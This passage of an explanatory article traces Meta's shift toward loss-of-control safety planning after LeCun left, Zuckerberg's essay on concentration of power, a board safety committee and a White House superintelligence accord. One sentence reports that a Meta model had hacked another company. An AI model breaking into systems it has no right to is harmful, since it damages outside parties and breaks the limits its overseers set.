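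The old framework covered only the first two areas. Just over three months after LeCun left, Meta was treating loss of control as something it had to prepare for.

The timing of the change is weak evidence that LeCun had been holding the company back. Models had become much better at working on their own by 2026. The European code of practice, which Meta had refused to sign, already required companies to assess loss of control, and Meta's competitors were doing so. Meta might well have made the same change with LeCun still on the staff, as it had set thresholds for biological weapons in 2025 despite his doubts about them. The change does show that the company's policy no longer matched his position on the risk he had dismissed most firmly.

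### Zuckerberg's own case against doom

On 10 August Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that in places sounds like LeCun's interviews. He is surprised that so many AI developers talk in a way "so filled with doom". He objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, and he proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". LeCun had made both arguments to Fridman in 2024.

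But Zuckerberg reaches this conclusion without LeCun's main premise. LeCun is calm because he thinks human-level AI is years away and will arrive slowly enough for engineers to correct their mistakes. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". According to the newsletter Sources, he also assumes that once models can improve themselves, every competitive lab will have to devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement or fall behind. He proposes building so much computing capacity that most of it can still serve people's own goals.

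If Zuckerberg is right about the speed, engineers will have little time to correct mistakes, and his case for safety has to depend on the balance of power. That balance could stop one company or government from dominating the others. It would help less if all the leading models shared a fault, or if competition kept developers from stopping to fix one.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Concentration of power does not explain an accident like that.

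Zuckerberg did propose a new check on Meta. An independent committee of its board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases meet them. Under the 2025 framework, senior managers made the final decision. The committee's independence is limited, though, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

### The White House accord

Seven weeks later, Zuckerberg took a similar idea to the whole industry. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

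*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and sent a draft to the other executives. Politico's sources called him the accord's chief architect, and Meta declined to comment. Microsoft and Amazon sent senior figures to the White House lunch but did not sign the accord.

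The one-page accord calls for four layers of oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says these include internal and external audits and board scrutiny. As signed, the accord had no penalties or timeline. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The White House was considering making the commitments binding.

Zuckerberg has now written the kind of safety provisions that LeCun told Fridman AI did not need. He still holds to Meta's preference for rules that it helps to write. An outside auditor could still make a difference, because Meta would no longer be the only judge of whether it kept its promises.
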